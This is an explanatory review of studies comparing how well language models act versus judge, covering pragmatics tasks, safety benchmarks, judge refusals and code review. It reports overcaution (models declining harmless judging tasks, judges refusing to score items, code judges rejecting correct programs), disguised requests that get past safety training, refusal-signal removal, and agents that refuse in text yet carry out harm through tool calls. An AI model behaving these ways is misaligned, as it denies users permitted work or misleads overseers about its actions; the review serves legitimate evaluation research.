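In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) used three tasks to test whether 14 models use language appropriately in context. They concluded that many of the models were substantially better at judging than at writing. Adjusting the scores for guessing removes much of that advantage.

| Task | Model | Writing | Judging | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
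|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False assumptions | Mistral-7B | 2% | 33% | +0.31 | −0.02 |
| False assumptions | Llama-8B | 16% | 44% | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| False assumptions | GPT-4o | 84% | 78% | −0.06 | −0.17 |
| Word choice | GPT-4o | 67% | 92% | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Word choice | GPT-5 | 100% | 86% | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| Word choice | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 82% | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| Deduction | Llama-8B | 3% | 51% | +0.48 | −0.01 |

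The first task used prompts with a false assumption built in, like "How old is the current king of France?" A model acted correctly if it challenged the assumption. As a judge, it labeled a reply as accepting the assumption, rejecting it or being unclear. Guessing among the three labels gives 33%, which is what Mistral-7B scored. The model also had an advantage as a judge, because the judging prompt spelled out the false assumption. On a second set of such prompts, GPT-4o's raw gap of +0.25 shrinks to +0.07.

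The word-choice task is a fairer comparison, since the writer and the judge each had two options. The writer filled a blank in a German sentence with one of two words, such as the equivalents of "the" and "a", and the judge marked a completed sentence as appropriate or not. Most models tended to write "a". Where the context called for "the" (as in "the sun", since there is only one), they often wrote the wrong word but recognized the mistake when judging. Where "a" was right, many wrote it almost every time, and some were worse at judging than at writing. Whether a model did better at writing or judging therefore depended partly on whether its habit happened to produce the right answer, as with the chatbot that declines every request.

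GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time, including where it was "the", so habit can't explain their reverse gaps. Every item they misjudged was one they had completed correctly. These two models were among the strongest in the study, and newer models have since replaced both.

In the deduction task, the writer supplied a color that made a conclusion follow from a set of statements, and the judge said whether a finished conclusion followed. GPT-5 was perfect in both roles. No other model got more than 56% of the true-or-false verdicts right, so the large positive gaps of several small models arise because they wrote poorly and judged near chance. GPT-4.1 wrote a correct color 69% of the time but judged correctly only 41% of the time, a reverse gap of 0.28 even before correction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also seems to have a reverse gap here, but the scoring program could read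 only 5% of its verdicts. Sieker and Zarrieß used a single wording of the judging prompt for each task, and a different wording might have changed the results.

### What a wrong verdict on a solved question shows

When a model answers a question correctly but then misjudges an answer to it, the test doesn't show why. The judging prompt differs from the question in length and format, contains an answer that may sway the model, and may set a different standard of correctness. The model may also have guessed when it answered the question. To separate these explanations, researchers need to change one feature of the prompt at a time.

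The design also needs an answer key, even when a model grades only its own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) uses no answer key and measures how often the two roles agree. Ten models produced something with a specified property and then judged whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then tried to solve its own version. After correction for chance, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on this test, statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and 0.86 when it gave an example of a concept and then judged whether the example was valid.

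A low score can come from a failure in either role. GPT-5.2 may have misjudged a properly rewritten question, or it may have left a correct option in place and then rightly chosen it. A high score doesn't prove competence, because a model that misunderstands a concept can apply the same misunderstanding in both roles. Mancoridis and Hitzig found signs of this in medicine, where models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the errors that physicians had confirmed, even after adjusting for their scores on ordinary tests.

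A judge from a different model family is less likely to share the misunderstandings of the model that wrote the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how well models filtered their own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from other families, and found judges from a different family especially effective. Post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text, made models less able to improve their own answers by filtering, but better at improving those of other families. A model's poor result at self-grading may therefore understate how useful it would be as a judge of other models' answers.

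## Tests of safe behaviour and safety judgement in the same model

A model that declines a harmful request produces nothing to compare other replies with, so its success at declining may be a poor guide to how well it can judge a finished reply. Mou and colleagues compared these two abilities in 13 models, including GPT-4 Turbo.

*SG-Bench* took 1,442 harmful requests from four existing collections, covering areas such as privacy, misinformation and malicious use, and gave each model three tasks. In the open task, the model received only the request. In the choice task, it saw a refusal and a harmful answer and was told to pick the better one, putting harmlessness first. In the verdict task, it labelled each of those two answers "safe" or "unsafe". GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the refusals, and an older OpenAI model had written the harmful answers by continuing an opening sentence that agreed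 to help.

All 13 models failed on less than 3% of the open requests, and all did worse on both judging tasks. The table gives failure rates for six of the models. The last two columns come from variants of the verdict task in which the model first explained its reasoning or first saw three worked examples.

| Model | Open request | Choice | Verdict | Verdict after reasoning | Verdict after examples |
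|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0% | 6.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0% | 20.5% | 10.6% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.4% | 31.6% | 32.3% | 44.9% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1% | 66.1% | 43.0% | 68.2% | 15.6% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 1.4% | 9.4% | 50.1% | 48.9% | 14.9% |

Twelve of the 13 models judged less accurately when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Mou and colleagues suggest that a model may write harmful content while reasoning that then biases its verdict. All 13 predate models trained to reason at length, so the result may not hold for current models.

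Examples made the verdicts more accurate in 10 of the 13 models. ChatGLM3-6B went from guessing to a failure rate of 15%. Three examples can't have taught it much about harm, and it had already picked the refusal 91% of the time in the choice task. Most of its earlier wrong verdicts therefore probably came from trouble with the task or the answer format. The same may be true of Llama 3 8B, which did worse than chance in the choice task until it was given examples.

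### What the failure rates count

Half of the answers in the verdict task were harmful, so a model that guesses is wrong half the time. After correction for guessing, Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.85 as a judge and Llama 3 8B scores 0.14, which would make their reverse gaps 0.15 and 0.84. But all the open requests were harmful, so these gaps could come from a habit of declining, as with the always-refusing chatbot.

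Mou and colleagues also scored the two roles differently, matching keywords for the verdicts and using Llama Guard, a moderation classifier, for the open replies. The choice of scorer can greatly affect the results. In a further test, four models scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to requests rewritten to get past its safety training. Llama Guard counted 15% of the replies as harmful, GPT-4 16%, Claude 3 30% and GPT-3.5 Turbo itself 39%. Scorers probably agree more on replies to plain requests, since nearly all of those replies are refusals.

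Some of the errors are still real inconsistencies. GPT-3.5 Turbo handled every open request safely, so all of its wrong verdicts concern requests it could handle. It had also written the refusals it judged, so each refusal it labeled "unsafe" would be a reverse case in the strict sense. The failure rate doesn't show how many refusals it mislabeled, because it combines false rejections of refusals with false acceptances of harmful answers.

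### Refusing to judge

Llama 2 13B failed 31.6% of the choice items. It picked the harmful answer on 17.8% and declined to choose on the other 13.9%. Asking which of two answers is safer is a harmless request, so declining it is a kind of over-refusal, triggered by the harmful text in the prompt. These refusals are a fault in the model's behaviour, but they lower its score for judgement. The refusal rate varies between models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo declined only 0.2% of the choice items.

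Refusals to judge can also disappear from the results. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe a small Brazilian Portuguese model that they tested with Claude as the judge. Claude was supposed to score six safety items from 1 to 10, but it refused to score two of them, whatever the model answered. The service returned each refusal as a normal response instead of an error, so the scoring program averaged the remaining four items without warning. Menezes and colleagues found the same omission in eight earlier result files.

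Every model in that test lost the same two items, so they were at least ranked on the same requests. But the average doesn't reflect how any model handled the two requests that Claude refused to score, which may well have been the most dangerous. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored items beside each average and recommend that others record how often the judge refuses.

The share of missing verdicts can be much larger. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tried three candidate models as judges of replies to harmful and harmless requests in English and ten African languages, retrying each blocked judgment up to three times. The table shows how often the judgment still failed.

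| Judge | Harmful requests, English | Harmful requests, African languages | Harmless requests, English | Harmless requests, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Fable 5's refusals to judge give some indication of whether a request is harmful. If every refusal counted as the verdict "this request is harmful" and everything else as "harmless", the balanced accuracy in African languages would be 80%. But the judge was supposed to assess the reply, and it could refuse both when a model properly declined a harmful request and when a model complied with it. A refusal therefore doesn't show whether the reply was safe.

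A refusal may also come from a filter that the provider runs around the model. In that case, the service is at fault, and the model itself might have given a correct verdict. The effect is the same for anyone choosing a judge. Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol.

A judge's measured accuracy can depend on how testers count its refusals. Suppose a judge refuses to assess 70 of 100 harmful replies and correctly labels the other 30 as harmful. Its accuracy on harmful replies is 100% if testers leave out the refusals and 30% if they count them as errors. A filter that blocks every reply the judge labels harmful or refuses to assess would stop all 100, but it would also block any harmless replies the judge refuses to assess. If testers report refusals separately, readers can work out the figure they need.

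### Misreading a refusal

Recognizing a refusal should be easier than judging whether a reply is harmful, because it takes no knowledge of weapons, poisons or computer security, but some models fail even at this. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (October 2025), Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues gave 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to ten open models, many of them small. They also tested a copy of each model from which they had removed an internal signal associated with refusing. Several of the models then judged whether the replies were refusals.

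SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labeled nearly all of their own families' replies to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 labeled as compliant. Qwen3 also gave refusal rates at or near 100% where ChatGPT-5 did not. But several judges counted too few refusals among the modified models' replies. Agnihotri and colleagues used ChatGPT-5 as the reference because its labels closely matched those of two human annotators, though they checked this on only ten prompts.

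The first mistake may happen because the judge labels a reply as a refusal based on the harmful prompt, not on the reply itself. That would be the same shortcut as labeling every reply to a dangerous question "unsafe". The comparison shows that a developer can't safely rely on a small model to monitor its own refusals. Because it uses counts of refusals for each model, it doesn't show which individual replies the judges misread.

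### Models that flag a request and then comply

Other researchers have found the opposite pattern, in which models judge better than they act. *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 500 harmful requests, each rewritten to disguise its purpose. Qwen2.5-72B labeled 100% of the requests harmful when asked to judge them, but responded safely to only 21% when given them as tasks. Nearly all the models showed a similar difference.

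The judging score has the same weakness as the acting score in *SG-Bench*. All 500 requests were harmful, so a judge that flags everything would score 100%. The instructions also encouraged flagging by asking whether a request contained anything potentially negative, dangerous or unethical. Testing harmless requests rewritten in the same way would have shown whether Qwen2.5-72B detected the harm or only reacted to the odd wording.

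The low acting score is harder to dismiss, because a judging prompt that encourages suspicion can't explain why the model complied with most of the requests. Even if some of its verdicts came from excessive caution, the model didn't show that caution when it acted.

Ding and colleagues also counted both kinds of inconsistency in two smaller models, using 480 disguised requests. The table combines those counts with the share of requests that drew a harmful response to show how often each model flagged the request and how often it responded safely. In two rows, the request came with a short reminder to behave responsibly.

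| Model | Flagged the request | Responded safely | Flagged it but complied | Did not flag it but responded safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 19% | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with reminder | 70% | 59% | 21% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 66% | 21% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with reminder | 64% | 89% | 2% | 27% |

Without the reminder, Llama 3.1 8B was only slightly better at judging requests than at responding to them safely, yet its verdict and its behavior disagreed on 36% of the requests. Adding the reminder, a few sentences in the prompt, reversed the difference, and the model's rate of safe responses was 25 percentage points higher than its rate of flagging. The sign of the gap in such a test therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

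### Harmful text inside a harmless task

A harmless request can also come with harmful material. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu et al., March 2026) combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine everyday tasks, such as translating, summarizing and explaining. GPT-5.2 produced harmful output in 36% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 39%, compared with 22% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo and 4% for Llama 3 8B. Translation was the riskiest task, averaging 51% across the nine models.

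Some of these responses may not be failures. Chu and colleagues point to a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public, but a content moderator or a historian may need an accurate translation of a hateful text. OpenAI's moderation classifier labeled the outputs. It scores only the text, not the user's reason for requesting it, so it will tend to flag an accurate translation of anything it would flag in the original.

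Chu and colleagues tested whether six older models could recognize the harm by asking them to translate 94 hateful texts, either directly or after a safety check. With the check, harmful output fell below 5% in five models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which translated all of the texts when asked directly, still translated 28% after the check. In every model, the decision to translate or refuse matched its own judgement in the check more than 93.5% of the time.

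This suggests that the models could judge the texts but usually didn't unless asked. Chu and colleagues call them "unwitting accomplices". But the experiment can't fully distinguish recognizing harm from becoming more cautious, because asking for a safety check also hints that something may be wrong. All 94 texts were hateful, so a model that began to refuse everything would look just as good, which adding harmless texts would have revealed. The high agreement between verdict and action is also less surprising because the model gave its verdict in the same response and could follow it.

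### Why plain and disguised requests give different answers

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. The plain requests in *SG-Bench* were of a kind that models are trained to decline, so acting safely was easy, while judging meant reading a longer prompt and labeling somebody else's reply. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, acting safely was harder because the disguise made the request resemble an ordinary task, and the model carried it out. The judging prompt included an instruction to look for harm, a hint the model didn't have when it responded to the request.

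*SG-Bench* contains some evidence for this explanation. When Mou and colleagues disguised the open requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate rose from 0% to 23.6%, more than twice its failure rate for verdicts. Six of the 13 models failed more often on disguised requests than on verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku, however, failed on only 0.02% of the disguised requests, so it still acted more safely than it judged.

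More recent models show the same weakness when they answer questions. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put Chinese questions to four large models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. Between 0.9% and 3.4% of the answers to 538 plain questions were unsafe, compared with 12% to 30% for 8,877 disguised versions. Separate models judged the answers, so the study doesn't compare answering and judging in the same model. However, two of the 21 disguise methods also made all seven judges miss more unsafe answers.

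The studies also asked models to judge different things. Mou and colleagues asked about replies, whereas Ding and colleagues asked about requests. A model could recognize every harmful request and still mislabel replies, for instance by marking a polite refusal as unsafe because the question was about explosives. Such a model would do well in Ding and colleagues' study and badly in Mou and colleagues'.

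A fair test would use the same requests to test the model's behaviour and its judgement. Some requests would be plain and others disguised, with harmless ones of both kinds. The model would then judge finished replies to those requests. Neither *SG-Bench* nor the tests by Ding and colleagues cover all these combinations, so the size of the gap between behaviour and judgement on disguised requests is uncertain even for the models they tested.

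### Paired tests from 2026

Some newer studies examine whether a model that refuses a request has recognized the danger. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as assistants for smart glasses, using 2,902 harmful requests paired with short videos from the wearer's point of view. Google's Gemini models gave unsafe responses to 46–58% of the requests, and the worst open model to 87%.

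In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each model what the user was trying to do and whether it could cause harm. If so, the model had to say who would suffer, how, and with what consequence. GPT-4.1 compared the answers with reference descriptions, and a model got credit only if it identified the intended action and earned at least three of five points for its description of the harm. This scoring had a balanced accuracy of 89% when compared with the majority opinion of three people.

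Asking a model to describe the harm tests its judgement better than asking for a "harmful" label, because a model can't describe the harm correctly just by flagging everything. Han and colleagues found that models often recognized a harm and still assisted with it. This supports the positive gap that Ding and colleagues reported, although the question about harm again gave the judge a hint that the actor lacked. Every request was harmful, so the test doesn't show how often the models would see harm in harmless requests.

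Two other papers examine refusals for signs that the model recognised the danger. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) calls a refusal "genuine" if it names or alludes to the specific danger and "blind" if it doesn't. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) applies a similar distinction to requests spread over several images. Many of the safe responses were superficial, and only a few strong models, such as GPT-5.1 and the Gemini family, consistently identified and explained the danger. GPT-4o-mini often gave the same generic refusal to very different requests.

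A model that gives a generic refusal may still have recognized the danger. Some developers may prefer short refusals, and a model that says only "I can't help with that" might be able to explain the problem if asked. The share of blind refusals is therefore an upper limit on the share made without recognizing the danger. Asking the model directly, as Han and colleagues did, is a better test of recognition.

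Poor language skills can also look like safe behaviour. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages because their replies were incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language. They call this "incidental non-assistance" and do not count it as safe. Such a model would get a perfect score for behaviour on a test that checks only for harmful content. If it also judged safety poorly, the results would show a reverse gap.

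The paper's data allow a fairer comparison than most, because each scenario has both harmless and harmful requests. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model adapted to African languages, classified the requests with an average F1 of 91%. Its responses scored only 55 out of 100 for safety in African languages and 77 in English. The two scales are not equivalent, so the difference isn't strictly a generator-verifier gap. Part of it probably arises because a good reply takes several sentences of Yoruba or Amharic, while a verdict takes one word.

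AI agents can also be inconsistent in another way, because they can write a reply and operate software at the same time. *Mind the GAP: Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents* (2026) reports cases in which an agent refused a harmful request in its text but carried it out through its commands to the software. Even with instructions that stressed safety, this happened 219 times across six models. Refusing a request is an action rather than a judgement, so these cases show a mismatch between two ways of acting. They also mean that a test based only on the text can overstate how safely an agent behaves and how closely its behaviour follows its stated position.

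### Training one ability and testing the other

If acting safely and judging safety drew on the same ability, training a model in one role should improve it in the other. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on verdicts for 2,520 harmful requests. This barely changed its behavior, as it gave harmful responses to 46% of disguised requests, compared with 51% before. But all the training requests were harmful, so the model may have learned little more than to answer "harmful" when asked for a verdict.

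Using the model's own judgements to train its replies worked much better. In the method that *SDGO* is named after, the model writes several replies to a request and then judges both the request and the replies. When it considers the request harmful, it earns a reward of 1 for a safe reply and −1 for a harmful one. A further judgement of whether the reply is appropriate discourages the model from refusing everything. After this training, the success rate of the disguised requests fell from 81% to 0% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 34% to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B.

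The rewards came from the models' own verdicts, so those verdicts must have contained information that the models had not been using when they acted. Training also raised the refusal rate on 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 2% to 6% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 6% to 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful responses to up to 4% of requests disguised in ways that had not appeared in training.

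Menezes and colleagues had less success with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In one attempt, their model learned to favor refusals over harmful replies in almost all the training pairs, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The training measure only records how the relative probability of two given replies has shifted, so a model can score well on it and still be most likely to begin its own reply by complying.

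Training a model to respond to requests has also improved its ability to judge them in at least one case. Azime and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on requests paired with suitable replies, without any safety labels. Its score for responding safely in African languages rose from 50 to 69, and its F1 for judging requests rose from 76% to 87%. But the refusals in the training data explained what was wrong with the request, so the model was learning to state a judgement as part of its reply. Training on refusals without explanations might not have had the same effect.

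## Judging computer code when tests decide who is right

Programs are easier to score than most other things a model writes, because a computer can run them. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes a function meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 35 and 21, it calls itself with 14 and 21, then repeats that call forever. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected the function, traced this example and wrote a repair. The repaired version passed a set of tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs, and the original failed them, so the tests confirmed both the model's verdict and its repair.

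According to *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025), running tests is the standard way to check that code meets its specification. But tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a flawed program can pass. *AlgoVeri* (2026) instead requires a machine-checked proof that a program is right for every input. This keeps flawed programs from passing, but a model that writes a correct program fails if it can't prove the program correct. Studies of model judges have mostly relied on tests.

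### Correct programs that models reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python programs from three public collections: HumanEval (164 tasks), MBPP (533) and QuixBugs (40). Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. The model saw the requirement and one program and had to say, without running the program, whether it met the requirement. The simplest prompt asked only for "yes" or "no", and another also asked for a reason. The longest asked the model, if it answered "no", to explain the fault and then repair the code.

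The table compares the simplest and longest prompts on HumanEval. The last two columns correct the judging score for guessing.

| Model | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, explain and repair | Buggy programs accepted, verdict only | Buggy programs accepted, explain and repair | Corrected score, verdict only | Corrected score, explain and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
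| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

All five models, since superseded, became stricter under the longest prompt. This was a poor trade for GPT-4o, which accepted four fewer buggy programs but rejected 77 more correct ones. Judges of trivia and mathematics answers tend instead to accept too many wrong answers. Code judges can also be too lenient. *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) describes models that imagine running a flawed program and wrongly conclude that it works.

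The request for an explanation must have changed these verdicts, rather than the writing of it, because the prompts put the verdict first. The longest prompt has instructions for what to do after a "no" but none for after a "yes", which may suggest that there is a fault to find. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their longer prompts may have led the models to apply a different standard.

An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), supports this reading. It tested a prompt that asked the model to describe what the program should do, describe what it does, and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct HumanEval programs, compared with 52% when it gave only a verdict. Explaining before the verdict, with no mention of repairs, therefore made GPT-4o more lenient. However,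 the study used only correct programs, so a prompt that made the model accept everything would have scored 100%. Results also vary a lot between studies. When GPT-4o gave only a verdict, its acceptance rate was 52% in this study and 74% in the later one.

### The reasons models give

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations the model gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed there was a logic error, often without naming an input that would make the program fail. In another 14.1% it invented a requirement, in 13.2% it claimed there was a mistake at a boundary (such as "<" where "≤" belonged), and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

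These explanations may not show why the models rejected programs, since they came after the verdicts. Some contradicted the verdict. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 contradictory replies, it rejected the program and then explained why the program was correct. When Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself, it usually accepted the program and then described a defect. A script that extracts only the "yes" or "no" would miss these contradictions.

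### Using the model's own repair as evidence

Jin and Chen's proposed remedy is a filter that checks a rejection by running the repair that comes with it. A script runs the original program and the repair on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs written by GPT-4o. There are four possible outcomes:

- If both versions pass the tests and give the same outputs on the extra inputs, the repair was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to "yes".
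- If the original passes and the repair fails, the model has damaged working code, and the verdict also becomes "yes".
- If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the model sees the failed tests and judges again, up to twice.

The filter cut the five models' average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points.

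The improvement comes from the tests more than from the models' judgement. Anyone with good tests for a program can run them directly and doesn't need a judge. The filter is more useful when good tests are missing, and Farrag found that it can work then too. In a replication with six newer models, the filter lowered false rejections on Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%, whether it used the benchmark's hidden tests or only the examples printed in the requirement. In most of the corrected verdicts, the repair and the original gave the same outputs, which a script can check without knowing the right answers.

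But the two versions often gave different outputs. Farrag checked 64 such cases with inputs that the requirement allowed. In 57 of them, the repair's output matched the requirement, so the "correct" program was wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

Farrag's replication found many problems with the benchmarks. The MBPP tests in Jin and Chen's released code never ran, because the code defined them without calling them. Every MBPP program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 buggy ones. The 533 MBPP tasks contained only 91 distinct tasks, most repeated with different bugs, so one mislabelled program could count against a judge several times. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs didn't compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which the longest prompt told the judge to ignore.

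Some requirements are also faulty. One MBPP task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and its example gives 4 as the answer for an input of 5. But the factorial of 4 is 24, which isn't divisible by 5. A judge can defend calling a program that reproduces this example either correct or incorrect.

The next table shows how the false rejection rate changes with the models and the labels. Farrag's models were GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. The last two rows also include Java programs.

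| Models and labels | Verdict only | Explain and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked with the best available tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after a search for remaining defects | 3.7% | 5.9% |

On the original labels, the newer models rejected about a third as many correct programs as the older ones. Part of the improvement may come from reasoning before giving a verdict. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length judged code much better than other models, which scored below 60%, when guessing would score 50%. But Farrag also changed other settings, so the comparison between older and newer models doesn't isolate the effect of better models.

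The drop in the last row has a different cause. Farrag found that 79 of the supposedly correct programs fail on valid inputs, and removed them. A model is right to reject such a program. For 29 of the 39 defective programs confirmed in the largest round of checks, a model that rejected the program had identified the defect. Jin and Chen used many of the same programs, so their false rejection rates are probably too high as well, though nobody has worked out by how much.

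Asking for an explanation and a repair still made the newer models stricter, but only by about two percentage points on the final labels. The explanations are also useful to developers. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations pointed to the planted bug 99.5% of the time, as graded by other models.

### Subtle defects

The models were also worse at catching defects that the benchmarks' authors had missed, a weakness not visible in the table. With the longest prompt, the six models accepted only 0.8% of the buggy programs, most of which contain a deliberately planted mistake. Farrag's counts imply that they accepted about 40% of the 79 programs with defects the benchmarks' authors had missed. The true rate for such defects is probably higher, because Farrag searched mainly among programs that at least one model had rejected.

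If those 79 programs replaced the planted bugs, the models' corrected score would fall from 0.93 to about 0.54. The lower score may be too harsh, since 29 of the programs fail only at numeric limits, for example when a number is too large for the computer's usual format. A reviewer could reasonably ignore such failures in a short exercise.

Subtle defects can also make a careless judge look accurate. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model than Haiku, rejected only 3.8% (about 16) of the 424 programs that had passed the best available tests, while Haiku rejected 18.6%. Opus must therefore have accepted at least 63 of the 79 defective programs. Its rate of "false" rejections was low partly because it missed real defects.

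Some current models are still too strict when they judge code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tests judges on matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs, with labels confirmed by simulation. Farrag reports that twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

### Comparing verdicts with the ability to write code

Jin and Chen did not ask their models to write the programs, so their results alone can't establish a reverse gap. GPT-4o's corrected judging score for a bare verdict was 0.71, which would be a reverse gap if the model could write more than 71% of the HumanEval programs. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports a model score of 164 out of 164 on HumanEval without outside help. Comparing the two scores would give a reverse gap of 0.29, but they come from different studies and don't show how many of the programs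 GPT-4o could write. HumanEval has also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen its solutions in training.

Weak tests can also make a reverse gap appear where none exists. Suppose the tests miss a defect in a program that the answer key marks as correct. A model that writes the same program gets full marks for acting, and a model that rejects it because of the defect loses marks for judging. A model that does both appears to act well and judge badly, even though its code is flawed and its judgment is correct.

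Farrag's data offer a better comparison, because the same models both judged and repaired programs. Their repairs of buggy programs passed the tests 93% of the time, or 85% where the strongest tests were available. Their corrected judging score, also with the longest prompt, was 0.93 on the final labels. These figures show no clear gap between repairing and judging. Repairing a program is easier than writing one, though, since most of the code is already there.

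### Finding an input that breaks a program

In a more demanding test, a model must prove that a program is flawed. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, collected 324 wrong solutions from the programming contest website Codeforces and named the set REFUTE. They told the model that the program was wrong and had it write a script that prints a valid input on which the program fails. A computer then compared the program's output on that input with the output of a correct solution.

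OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, broke at most 8.9% of the programs when it didn't see the correct solution. DeepSeek-R1 broke 8.6%. Letting the models run code and try again helped DeepSeek-R1 slightly but not o3-mini. Yet Sinha and colleagues estimated that o3-mini could solve 48.7% of the same problems and DeepSeek-R1 44.0%.

They calculated these solving rates from ratings like those used in chess, instead of asking the models to solve the problems. If a model has rating r and a problem has rating p, then

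chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((p − r)/400))

With its rating of 2130, o3-mini would have an even chance of solving a problem rated 2130 and a 9% chance of solving one rated 2530. This estimate assumes that a rating earned in other contests carries over to these problems. It also doesn't identify which problems o3-mini could solve, so there is no way to count cases in which the model solved a problem but failed to break a wrong solution to it.

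One result weakens this objection. When Sinha and colleagues showed o3-mini the correct solution along with the wrong one, it still broke the wrong one only 9.3% of the time, so not knowing how to solve the problem was not the main obstacle. Search helped some models more than reading the solution did. DeepSeek-V3 broke 15.1% of the programs when it wrote a generator of random inputs and a computer ran both solutions on them until their outputs differed.

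The choice of programs also made the test harder. Sinha and colleagues preferred solutions that had passed all of the contest's own tests before another contestant broke them, then those that had passed many tests. They removed 58 solutions that simple random inputs could break. If o3-mini had also received those and broken them all, its success rate would have been about 23%. But its success on the remaining programs was not clearly related to how many tests they had passed.

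REFUTE requires a counterexample, but a judge can reach a correct verdict without one. A judge that suspected a flaw in each of the 324 programs would give the right verdict every time, even if it couldn't find a single failing input. The success rate matters more for Christiano's proposal, in which one AI system searches for flaws and people confirm them. If 20 of 100 programs are flawed, a searcher that finds 9% of the flaws exposes about two of those programs, leaving about 18 flawed programs among the other 98.

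### Newer results on breaking programs

A year later, newer models did much better on a related test. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a model run the program, test its suspicions and revise an input that doesn't work. The models tried to break wrong contest solutions that had passed an existing benchmark's tests. The table compares the share of these solutions each model broke with the share of problems it solved after Shi and colleagues added stronger tests.

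| Model | Problems solved | Wrong solutions broken |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.6% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.5% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning | 59.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 47.5% | 10.0% |

If DeepSeek V3.2 were the searcher, the earlier example would end with 7 flawed programs among 87 (8%) instead of 18 among 98, assuming the flaws are as easy to find as those in the *CodeHacker* test.

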